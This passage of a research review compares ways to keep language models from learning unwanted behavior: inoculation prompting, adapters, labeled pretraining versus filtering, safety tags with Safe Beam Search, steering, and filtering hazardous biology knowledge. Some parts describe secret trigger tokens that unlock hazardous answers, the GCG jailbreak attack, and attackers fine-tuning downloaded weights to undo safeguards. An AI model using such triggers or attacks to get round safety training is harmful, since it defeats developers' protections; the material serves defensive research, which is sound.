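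The label is now a set of weights, so users can't type it into a prompt. Riché and colleagues found fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers with their basic adapter than with inoculation prompting. More complex adapters preserved more of the desired behavior but generally had more triggers.

The adapters were most useful where an instruction couldn't produce the bad behavior before training. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: a cipher the model couldn't yet write, hate speech it refused to produce, and flattery from a base model that followed instructions unreliably. In these tests, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods overall, while all adapter versions were among the best at suppressing the bad behavior. A developer can train a behavior into an adapter even when the original model can't or won't perform it.

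Across nine tasks, the adapters achieved a better tradeoff between suppressing bad behavior and keeping good behavior than the other methods did. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The basic adapter suppressed bad behavior strongly but kept less of the good behavior than inoculation prompting did. The experiments included models trained on clean versions of the data, which a developer who has only mixed examples couldn't obtain by filtering.

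### Labeling and filtering compared

Stratified inoculation prompting, a method from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, puts the written instruction only on the mixed examples instead of on every example. The clean examples get a variety of prompts that don't ask for the bad behavior, including some that reject it, and are repeated until they make up 25 percent of training. This brings the method closer to conditional training, because the model sees both kinds of examples and can learn what separates them.

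When prompts didn't request the undesired behavior, it scored an average of 52.9 out of 100 across the six tasks after ordinary inoculation and 22.4 after the stratified version. Repeating the clean examples was only part of the reason, since ordinary inoculation still retained less of the desired behavior and allowed more of the undesired behavior when it used the same examples as often as the stratified version did.

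The study also includes filtered baselines, which train only on clean examples. In the table, 0 is the score of the model before fine-tuning. For the desired behavior, 100 is the score of the model trained on about 5,000 clean examples. For the undesired behavior, 100 is the score of a model trained only on mixed examples without an instruction.

| Training data | Desired behavior | Undesired behavior under prompts that don't request it |
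|---|---|---|
| About 250 clean examples, used once | 56.0 | 11.6 |
| The same 250, repeated about 20 times | 91.0 | 4.6 |
| About 5,000 different clean examples | 100 | 5.2 |
| Stratified inoculation, with 250 clean examples | 97.0 | 11.5 |

With only 250 clean examples, training on labeled examples strengthened the desired behavior more than repeated filtering did, but it also left more of the undesired behavior. This comparison is less clear than the scores suggest, because the researchers excluded 287 of the repeated-filtering models' 600 answers on the financial task, mostly for being too garbled to score. The low figure of 4.6 leaves those answers out. With 5,000 different clean examples, filtering had better average scores in both columns, but a developer who starts with 250 can't get the other 4,750 by filtering.

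Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested judge errors. When 5 percent of the supposedly clean examples were mixed, the average score for undesired behavior rose from 22.4 to 29.7. At 25 percent, close to the 21 percent in the worked example, it rose to 43.8. The opposite error had little effect. Even when half of the examples with the instruction were actually clean, the score changed only from 22.4 to 20.1. A developer using this method should therefore accept an example as clean only when the evidence is strong, and add the instruction to any doubtful ones. However, the errors in these tests were random, while a real judge might repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad behavior.

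### When discarding is safer

Discarding bad examples is safer than labeling them when enough clean examples remain to teach the desired behavior. On the financial task, stratified inoculation left a harm score of 28.6 out of 100 under prompts that didn't ask for reckless advice, compared with 3.9 after training on 5,000 clean examples. A single pass over only 250 clean examples also left a lower score than inoculation, 9.5, but taught much less of the financial vocabulary. A developer training a model for that vocabulary would need more clean examples before discarding the bad ones became practical.

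Training on good outputs only is also safer when users can write their own prompts and the bad behavior would be dangerous if they asked for it. After stratified inoculation on the French task, the model scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals when the prompt contained the original instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by pairing some clean answers with the instruction, but a substantial amount of the undesired behavior remained even when half of the answers paired with it were clean. They also tied the behavior to a secret word, which a developer could remove from users' requests. This made other prompts much less effective at producing the behavior, but the researchers did not search systematically for prompts that would still work. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models were more likely to obey requests for the bad behavior after inoculation than after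 training without inoculation.

A developer should also prefer to discard bad examples when they would teach a dangerous ability the model doesn't yet have. In the cipher test, the inoculation prompt couldn't make the model write the cipher before training, and it didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. An adapter suppressed the cipher better, but the developer had to train it separately on the behavior they wanted to avoid.

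Finally, inoculation prompting requires the developer to know what the bad behavior is, because the instruction has to describe it. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code after training with an instruction that mentioned only malice. If a judge can tell that an output is bad but nobody can say why, a developer can still discard the output.

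## What happens when bad pretraining text is labeled instead of removed?

Labeling toxic text during pretraining can reduce toxic output much more than removing it, but the benefit depends on putting the good label in the prompt. In the comparison that matched the two methods most closely, removing toxic text did slightly better when the prompt had no label. People wrote most of the text in these experiments, so the reference policy is mainly the web rather than an earlier model. Only a few percent of that text is seriously toxic, and a developer who removes it can often find clean text to replace it.

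### Labels and filters in small models

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three separate tasks were to generate less toxic text, to generate less personal information, and to write Python code that follows the standard style guide. The first two tasks used documents from the Pile, and the third used Python files from GitHub.

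In conditional training, the model learned to predict both the text and the control tokens on sentences and lines of code, so it also learned to anticipate bad sentences. To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

The researchers filtered out whole documents, not individual sentences or lines. They averaged the scores of each document's sentences or lines, discarded documents with a poor average, and made several passes over the rest until the model had trained on as many tokens as the other models.

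They also tried three other objectives: unlikelihood training, advantage-weighted regression, and reward-weighted regression, which bases each passage's weight on its score alone.

To measure bad behavior, they scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same tools that had scored the training text. To measure general ability, they took $N$ texts $x_n$ written by GPT-3 and calculated

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{p_\theta(x_n)}.$$

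The result is lower when the small model gives GPT-3's writing a higher probability. The code experiments used Codex, a programming model related to GPT-3.

### A split verdict

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by 92 percent, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. None of the other four objectives produced less toxic text or stayed closer to GPT-3. On the other two tasks, no other objective beat conditional training on both measures at once. It was the only one of the five that was unbeaten in this way on all three tasks.

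Filtering came first or second at reducing bad outputs on every task, and it produced the best Python style. But on the Python style and personal information tasks, it lost the most capability of the five methods, as measured by distance from Codex or GPT-3.

On HumanEval, a direct test of programming that runs the model's code to see whether it solves a problem, the models trained with scores generally did worse than one with ordinary pretraining. When models had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering closed the gap, and conditional training did no better than filtering. Filtering therefore preserved the most programming ability on this test, even though it took the model furthest from Codex. Distance from Codex probably counts harmless differences too, since a model that avoids untidy formatting will give Codex's untidy code a low probability even if it programs equally well. Korbak and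 colleagues acknowledge that their measure favors models trained the way GPT-3 was.

Conditional training did about as well as ordinary pretraining on language tests. It was slightly more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closest to ordinary pretraining after fine-tuning on a set of text-classification tasks. Conditionally trained models used a narrower range of words across their samples, and filtering had a similar but smaller effect, but neither method made individual samples noticeably more repetitive. Prompts written to provoke bad outputs could still succeed against every model, although labels and filtering generally gave the most protection.

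### Was it the labels that made the difference?

The two methods also differed in that the labels applied to individual sentences, while the filter kept or removed whole documents. For toxicity, the filter kept only documents with an average score below about 0.0008. One sentence with a score of 0.9 would exclude a document with a thousand harmless ones, because it alone raises the average to about 0.0009. With sentence labels, the model could still learn from the thousand harmless sentences.

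Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models as a stand-in for unwanted abilities. Filtering individual tokens removed as much of it as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. A sentence-level filter might therefore have done better in the comparison with labels.

The filtered models also repeated their data. If a filter discards half of the documents, a model with a fixed token budget trains on each remaining document twice, while conditional training uses twice as many different documents once each. A developer with plenty of clean text wouldn't have this disadvantage, but it could get worse where text is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines that situation and found that, with enough computing power, large models benefited from text that filters would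 normally reject. Its experiments kept low-quality text without labels, so they don't show what labels add, but they suggest that filtering can discard something useful.

### A filter with replacement text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, avoided both problems. They divided their text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. About 4 percent of the samples scored 0.5 or more. Their filter replaced these samples with non-toxic ones, so every model trained on the same number of samples. The filter and the labels both applied to whole samples.

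They tried two kinds of label, MEDA and INST. MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.1" before clean samples and "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic ones. INST uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Neither method labels every sample. INST labels 90 percent of the toxic samples and 90 percent of those with toxicity scores below 0.1, which leaves about 65 percent of all samples unlabeled.

The researchers then drew 25 short continuations of each test prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. The table shows how much each method reduced this probability, averaged over two model sizes and two amounts of data.

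| Reduction in the probability of a toxic continuation (percent) | Non-toxic label before the prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with replacement | | 17 |
| MEDA | 54 | about 11 |
| INST | 61 | about 7 |

Prabhumoye and colleagues report the effect of adding the label, and the two approximate figures come from subtracting that effect. When the prompt included the label, both kinds of conditional training did far better than filtering, but with a plain prompt they did somewhat worse.

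The weak result with plain prompts makes sense given which samples had labels. A model that exactly fits its data will imitate the unlabeled text when the prompt has no label. INST labeled most of the cleanest samples, so about 94 percent of the unlabeled samples scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Filtering, by contrast, changed the text that the model imitates by default.

Some of the gain with the label may also have come from its wording alone. A sentence that announces a non-toxic post could make any language model more polite, and the researchers didn't try it on the filtered model or the ordinary one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found an effect like this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Putting "en.wikipedia.org" before the output made even an ordinary pretrained model less toxic, although the effect was stronger in a model trained with web addresses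 as labels.

The replacement filter did not noticeably reduce general ability. Models trained with each of the three methods scored, on average, within 1 percent of the ordinary model over five language tests. On tests of recognizing offensive text, the filtered models improved by 2.5 percent and the labeled ones by 1.3 to 1.4 percent, so a model can recognize toxic text without training on the worst of it. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the filtered model can recognize such text because it assigns it a very low probability.

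Filtering out whole documents without replacing them had worse results. In a separate test on a 357-million-parameter model, this filter reduced the probability of a toxic continuation by 4.6 percent, compared with 16 percent for the replacement filter on a similar model. It also lowered performance by 1 percent on the language tests and 8 percent on recognizing offensive text. The two filters had different baselines, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that part of the damage often blamed on filtering comes from how developers filter.

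The advantage of labels over filtering didn't shrink in a larger model. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the probability of toxic continuations by 69.5 percent when the prompt had the label, while filtering reduced it by 19.6 percent. More precise labels were less useful. When the researchers replaced MEDA's two values with each sample's exact score, the reduction in one small model fell from 36 to 7 percent.

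Google also used control tokens in PaLM 2, a family of models from 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite this as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data. This suggests that labels are practical in a large commercial model, but Korbak and colleagues describe the work only briefly and don't compare the labels with a filter.

### A tag that warns of harmful text

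The model can also keep the label as a warning that it learns to predict, so nobody has to put a good token in the prompt. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in text that their classifiers judged unsafe. The tags amounted to 5 percent of the length of the text, and safe text had none. A model trained this way should give the tag a probability of about 5 percent at any point in clearly unsafe text and close to zero in safe text. If it is unsure, the probability falls in between, at roughly

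$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

The tag's probability therefore works as a built-in detector. A decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses it to steer the output:

1. Keep several partly written answers and extend each with its likeliest next tokens.
2. Calculate the probability that the tag would come next after each extended answer.
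3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining answers and repeat.

This takes more computation than ordinary sampling, because the model has to look one token ahead for every candidate. The steering also depends on the decoding program, so anyone who runs the model with an ordinary sampler loses it.

The full method combined the tags with several kinds of rewritten text. In the ablations, Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them standard safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onward adds something to the setup in the previous row.

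| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (percent) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten versions of mildly to moderately unsafe text | 33.6 |
| Plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1 |
| Plus educational texts about why the content is harmful | 20.0 |
| Plus tags, with Safe Beam Search | 8.4 |

In the last step, the tags and the decoding method together cut the success rate by more than half. But the ablations don't separate the effect of training on tags from the effect of searching for safer outputs during decoding. They also don't include a model trained on the raw text with tags alone, so they don't show whether tagging could replace the rewriting.

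Strict filtering made the models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns, but the difference is only 5 points. Their filter was also far stricter than the one that removed the worst 4 percent of samples. It kept only text with a safety score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the classifiers often gave harmless text a higher score. The strict filter had almost no effect on general ability, with an average of 42.7 percent on nine standard tests compared with 42.8 percent for raw text. That is less damage than the researchers' own warning about lost factual knowledge would suggest. (Whether toxic text helps even without a label is a separate question, raised by *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025).)

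### Do the labels have to be there from the start?

Labeling text from the start of pretraining usually works better than adding labels later. Korbak and colleagues trained models without labels for the first 50 or 90 percent of their tokens, then with labels for the rest. The average score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth.

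The models with late labels saw fewer labeled sentences and also had to learn two new tokens. Their performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the switch to labeled text, about a third of the training in the shortest version. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of seeing more labels.

The harmfulness tag gave a similar result. When Maini and colleagues introduced it only during instruction tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the GSM8K fine-tuning, compared with about 8 percent when the tag had been in the pretraining data.

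The best time to introduce rewritten texts, refusals and tags can depend on how developers sample from the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same material and a model of the same size, trained on 600 billion tokens. Training began with safe text only, and the other material was added after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. Introducing it from the start worked best with Safe Beam Search, which relies on the tag. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models came from introducing it after 20 or 60 percent, and training on safe text throughout was the least safe option. That last result agrees with the earlier one on strict filtering but isn't independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and used the same data.

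*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing while keeping the amount of material the same. Short first-person reflections were added to all the harmful documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. Each reflection responds to the passage before it, based on a written set of values. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same ones only in the last phase. The early version followed the written values more faithfully and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its lead on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger models also trained on five times as much text. The late version was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Starting early therefore seemed to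 help the model learn values, while resistance to jailbreaks seemed to depend more on recent training.

### Making the model work without a label

A model that has always seen labels can do badly when they are missing. Gao and colleagues measured this with labels that gave each document's source, such as "en.wikipedia.org", rather than its quality. When every training document had its web address in front, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3 percent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 percent after ordinary pretraining. The test questions had no address, so their format was unfamiliar to the model.

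The remedy is to train with labels for the first 90 percent of pretraining and on unlabeled documents for the last 10 percent, a cooldown phase that continues the same learning-rate schedule. This raised the model's average score to 56.7 percent, higher than ordinary pretraining and equal to an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text. Mixing in the same proportion of unlabeled documents from the start gave 56.4 percent, so most of the benefit came from including some unlabeled text, and its timing had a smaller effect.

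After the cooldown, putting an address before the prompt still changed the model's answers, and "en.wikipedia.org" reduced toxic output several-fold compared with ordinary generation. Random strings improved test scores as much as the addresses did, so the improvement did not depend on what the addresses meant. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents. Similarly, arbitrary strings could separate good from bad samples in negative-aware training.

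With quality labels, a developer must also decide whether to include toxic text in the cooldown. INST's result with plain prompts suggests that if the plain documents in this last phase include toxic ones, the model learns to write toxic text by default. A developer could instead keep the bad text under its label for most of training and use only clean text in the cooldown, which would combine conditional training with a filter at the end. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, because their labels recorded sources rather than quality. The idea is plausible because inoculation prompting in fine-tuning worked better when some clean examples came without the bad instruction.

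Another solution is to make the label part of the chat format. Minder and colleagues put a special assistant marker before every reflection during pretraining, and the same marker comes before the model's replies in conversation, so users never have to supply it. Later training still has to connect the two uses of the marker, and the benefits shrank when the conversations in that training didn't match the values in the reflections.

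### When the aim is to remove knowledge

Labeling works less well than filtering when the bad text contains dangerous facts, because the model still learns those facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats kept models from learning the unwanted knowledge, and that this protection held up against attempts to undo it. Filtering didn't seem to offer such lasting protection against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that these tendencies don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up even from cleaned data.

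*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to control dangerous knowledge with a label. It puts a special token before hazardous sentences, then fine-tunes the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them otherwise. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell by more than 75 percent, while the model kept about 90 percent of its ability in neighboring subjects. But the model has also been trained to give hazardous answers, so the developer has to protect the token. The experiments used models that had already finished pretraining and instruction tuning. Nobody has yet tested the method from the start of pretraining, when a model first acquires the knowledge.

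### How large were the tests?

The table lists the largest model in each of the main pretraining comparisons that included some form of filtering.

| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | What the bad text received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 3.3 billion | A token on each sentence or line |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 8.3 billion | about 300 billion | A sentence on most toxic samples |
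| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | Tags, rewriting and refusals |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 500 billion | Written reflections |

The largest direct test of simple labels against filtering is the 2023 experiment on a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained a model of almost the same size, but on only 80 billion tokens and with source labels. The newer experiments used more text but smaller models, and they changed other things besides the labels.

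In the comparison by Minder and colleagues, the filtered model processed the same batches as the others but learned nothing from the harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. The models with reflections throughout pretraining did better than the filtered model on the written values, the moral dilemmas and jailbreaks, but they had also trained on 2.7 billion tokens of commentary that expressed the desired values, half of it attached to harmless text. All the models then went through the same conversation training, which the researchers had designed around those values. The commentary alone could explain the advantage, without any contribution from the harmful documents. The reflections also come after the text, so the model learns to write an evaluation of the text rather than to write text that matches an evaluation.

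No published experiment appears to compare labels with a well-matched filter in a model above 10 billion parameters. The evidence from smaller models is mixed. INST kept its advantage as models grew, but Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective with size, over about a hundredfold range of compute.

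## Does toxic text in pretraining make a model easier to control?

Toxic text in pretraining can make a small model easier to steer away from toxicity later, at least when the rest of its training text contains almost none. The main evidence is a 2025 experiment that used unlabeled toxic text, so it bears on whether to include such text, not whether to label it. Evidence on unwanted knowledge, such as medical facts, points the other way. Models that had never read the medical words in their training text were easier to train to refuse medical questions.

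### What removing toxic text cost in 2023

Early developers filtered for quality much more often than for toxicity. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, list 17 well-known language models. All were trained on data that had passed some kind of quality filter, but only four on data that had passed a toxicity filter. To test the effects of such filters, they pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile and on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API, the classifier that Prabhumoye and colleagues also used, and removed every document above a threshold. The strictest threshold removed about 40 percent of each collection.

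The table gives the percentage change compared with a model trained on the unfiltered collection. The researchers fine-tuned every model on examples of the task before testing it on question answering or recognizing toxic text.

| Documents removed if they score above | Question answering (C4) | Recognizing toxic text (the Pile) | Toxic output (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
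| 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| 0.7 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| 0.3 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −31.1 |

Stricter filters reduced toxic output, but they also made models slightly worse at recognizing toxic text and at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues caution that the drop in question answering might come from having less training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of their other filters also removed text but improved question answering. Removing the lowest-quality 9 percent of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5 percent. Removing the 8 percent of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores raised them by 1.7 percent and gave the best recognition of toxic text, but it also raised toxic output by 15.6 percent.

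Filtering out toxic documents probably hurts a model partly because those documents also contain useful text. The documents that the classifier scored as toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. Books scored high for both toxicity and quality, since they combine well-edited prose with strong language and sex. A filter that drops whole documents therefore removes a lot of good writing. Prabhumoye and colleagues, who replaced toxic samples with clean ones, found that their filtered models got slightly better at recognizing offensive text.

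These results suggested that developers had to choose between a less toxic model and a more capable one. But the tests of toxic output used models straight from pretraining, which few people now use.

### Why more toxic text might help

A finished model's toxicity also depends on how well later training can remove it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues that removal works better when the model has a clear internal representation of toxicity, and that the model needs enough toxic text in pretraining to form one.

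At each point in a network, its internal signals are a list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A network stores more concepts than it has numbers, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

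Overlap matters because developers can use a technique called steering, which makes a model less toxic by pushing its signals away from the toxicity direction. Suppose the toxicity direction and the direction for a harmless topic have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the signals 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from the harmless topic, which makes the model worse at that topic. With an overlap of 0.4, this side effect is half as large.

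The researchers first studied entanglement in a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even if the directions spread out as evenly as possible, their average entanglement can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}} \approx 0.43.$$

In the trained transformer, features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features with little data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that average as the researchers added data. More data on a rare concept can therefore reduce its entanglement to the level of common ones. The toy model gives no reason to expect further benefits once toxic text is as common as everything else.

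### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the main experiment, the researchers pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, training each version twice. Unlike a filter, this design removes no clean text, but the models with more 4chan also trained on more text in total.

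Adding 4chan posts did not visibly reduce general ability. After equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2 percent without 4chan and 32.8 percent when 4chan made up a fifth of the data. Guessing would give 25 percent, so accuracy had little room to fall.

The researchers tested whether the model represented toxicity more clearly by training probes, simple classifiers that read the signals in one part of a network. They trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from different tokens, using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95 percent confidence interval) in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The difference is small, but the model with 4chan data also had more heads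 with high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads.

Of the 50 vocabulary entries closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained on data that included 4chan, compared with about 6 in the clean model.

### Does toxicity become easier to remove?

The researchers steered each model by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads during generation, without changing its weights. They tested three steering strengths and compared steering to prompting the model for respectful text, SFT on general instruction data, and DPO on general preference data.

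The table compares the clean model with the model whose pretraining data was 10 percent 4chan text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The prompts came from Toxigen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment harmed the model's predictions in general.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
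|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering cut its toxicity score by two thirds, but cut the clean model's by only an eighth. DPO also worked much better on the 4chan model, while SFT did little for either.

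Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the model with 4chan data, but it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means that the model assigned the correct next token, on average, only a little over half the probability it had before. The same setting did less harm to the clean model, so it is fairer to compare the two at a similar loss than at the same steering strength. Compared this way, the model with 4chan data had a fairly large advantage on Toxigen. Its toxicity score was 8.2 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.8 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.

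On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts from the web, steering gave the model with 4chan almost no advantage over the clean one once the loss was similar. At the same two settings, the model with 4chan scored 14.3 and the clean one scored 13.3. The added posts may have suited Toxigen unusually well, because its statements are about minority groups, which 4chan users often attack. After DPO, the model with 4chan also had an advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, scoring 13.0 compared with 29.7 for the clean one.

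More toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15 percent (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20 percent. The researchers advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment, which would be expensive for a large model because each attempt requires a new pretraining run.

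They also tested resistance to GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 requests against the clean model and 82 percent against the model trained with 4chan data. Strong steering reduced these figures to 46 and 38.5 percent. That difference is 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, and a damaged model may fail to write a usable harmful answer.

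### Why the result doesn't favor labels

The 4chan posts had no labels, so the experiment compares adding toxic text with leaving it out and doesn't test conditional training. The missing labels are also part of the reason the untreated model with 4chan was more toxic, since its training didn't teach it to keep what it learned from those posts out of its ordinary writing.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* includes MEDA and INST, the labeling methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues, as baselines. They scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, compared with 16.3 for weak steering of the model trained on C4 with 4chan. But the paper doesn't specify whether the labeled models also trained on 4chan or on C4 alone. If they trained on C4 alone, there was almost no toxic text to label, so the comparison can't establish whether labels or later steering make better use of toxic data.

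Steering still needs ratings, but only after pretraining, when the developer trains probes on several thousand rated statements. This is far less work than labeling billions of tokens. However, the developer has to apply the steering whenever the model runs, and anyone who has the weights can switch it off and use the more toxic original model. Conditional training has a similar weakness when the prompt has no good label.

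The choice of data also limits what the result shows. Posts on 4chan have their own slang, format and favorite subjects, so a model could learn to tell them from C4 without learning much about toxicity in general. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum would have shown how much of the benefit came from variety alone. C4 is also cleaner than an ordinary web crawl, because its makers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. A developer with an ordinary crawl, which already includes some toxic pages, might find that leaving it unfiltered is enough, or that it already contains more toxic text than is useful.

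The models were also small by current standards, with about a billion parameters and at most 25.7 billion training tokens. The researchers consider the relationship between the amount of toxic text and later control an open question, and they haven't tested it for other kinds of bad data.

### Medical knowledge gave the opposite result

If a model needs to know toxic text to avoid it, it might also need to know a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this in their experiments on medical knowledge, which compared three ways of filtering:

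- Document filtering leaves out every document that a classifier considers medical.
- Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Slinko and colleagues treated harmful steps the same way.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal had by far the largest effect. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

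The researchers then fine-tuned these models to refuse common health questions and answer other requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new examples of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other requests hardly any more often. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

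Document filtering made the model harder to control. After the same training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it hadn't learned which to refuse. The remaining documents may have contained enough medical words that these didn't stand out to the model, but too little about medicine for it to learn the subject properly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

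The results on token removal seem to contradict those on toxic text, but Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks are different. A model trained without medical terms can refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic text consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text. Its toxicity depends on how those words are combined, and filtering removes the examples of people combining them to insult or threaten someone.

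To check this explanation, they trained probes to separate medical text from other text. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models had trouble telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it allow one branch and refuse another. The refusal test also used ordinary requests on familiar subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model would wrongly refuse harmless questions about other subjects it had rarely read about.

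### Keeping hazardous facts out of the model

Some knowledge is so dangerous that a developer doesn't want the model to have it at all. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering for this purpose on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using published biology as a safer substitute for knowledge about biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, or about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

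They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, while existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the strongest of these safeguards, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

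Labeling the same documents would work against this aim, because the facts would stay in the model's weights. An attacker who can download the weights could add the label to a prompt or fine-tune the model until the label no longer affects its output. The experiment didn't include a labeled model, so we don't know how long such an attack would take.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biology papers to keep the subject but make the facts wrong, and they mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

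Filtering doesn't protect against information that someone supplies in the prompt. When a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. This can be an advantage if people can use the model only through the developer's own service, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Like a secret label, this would allow different behavior for different users, but without storing the facts in the model.

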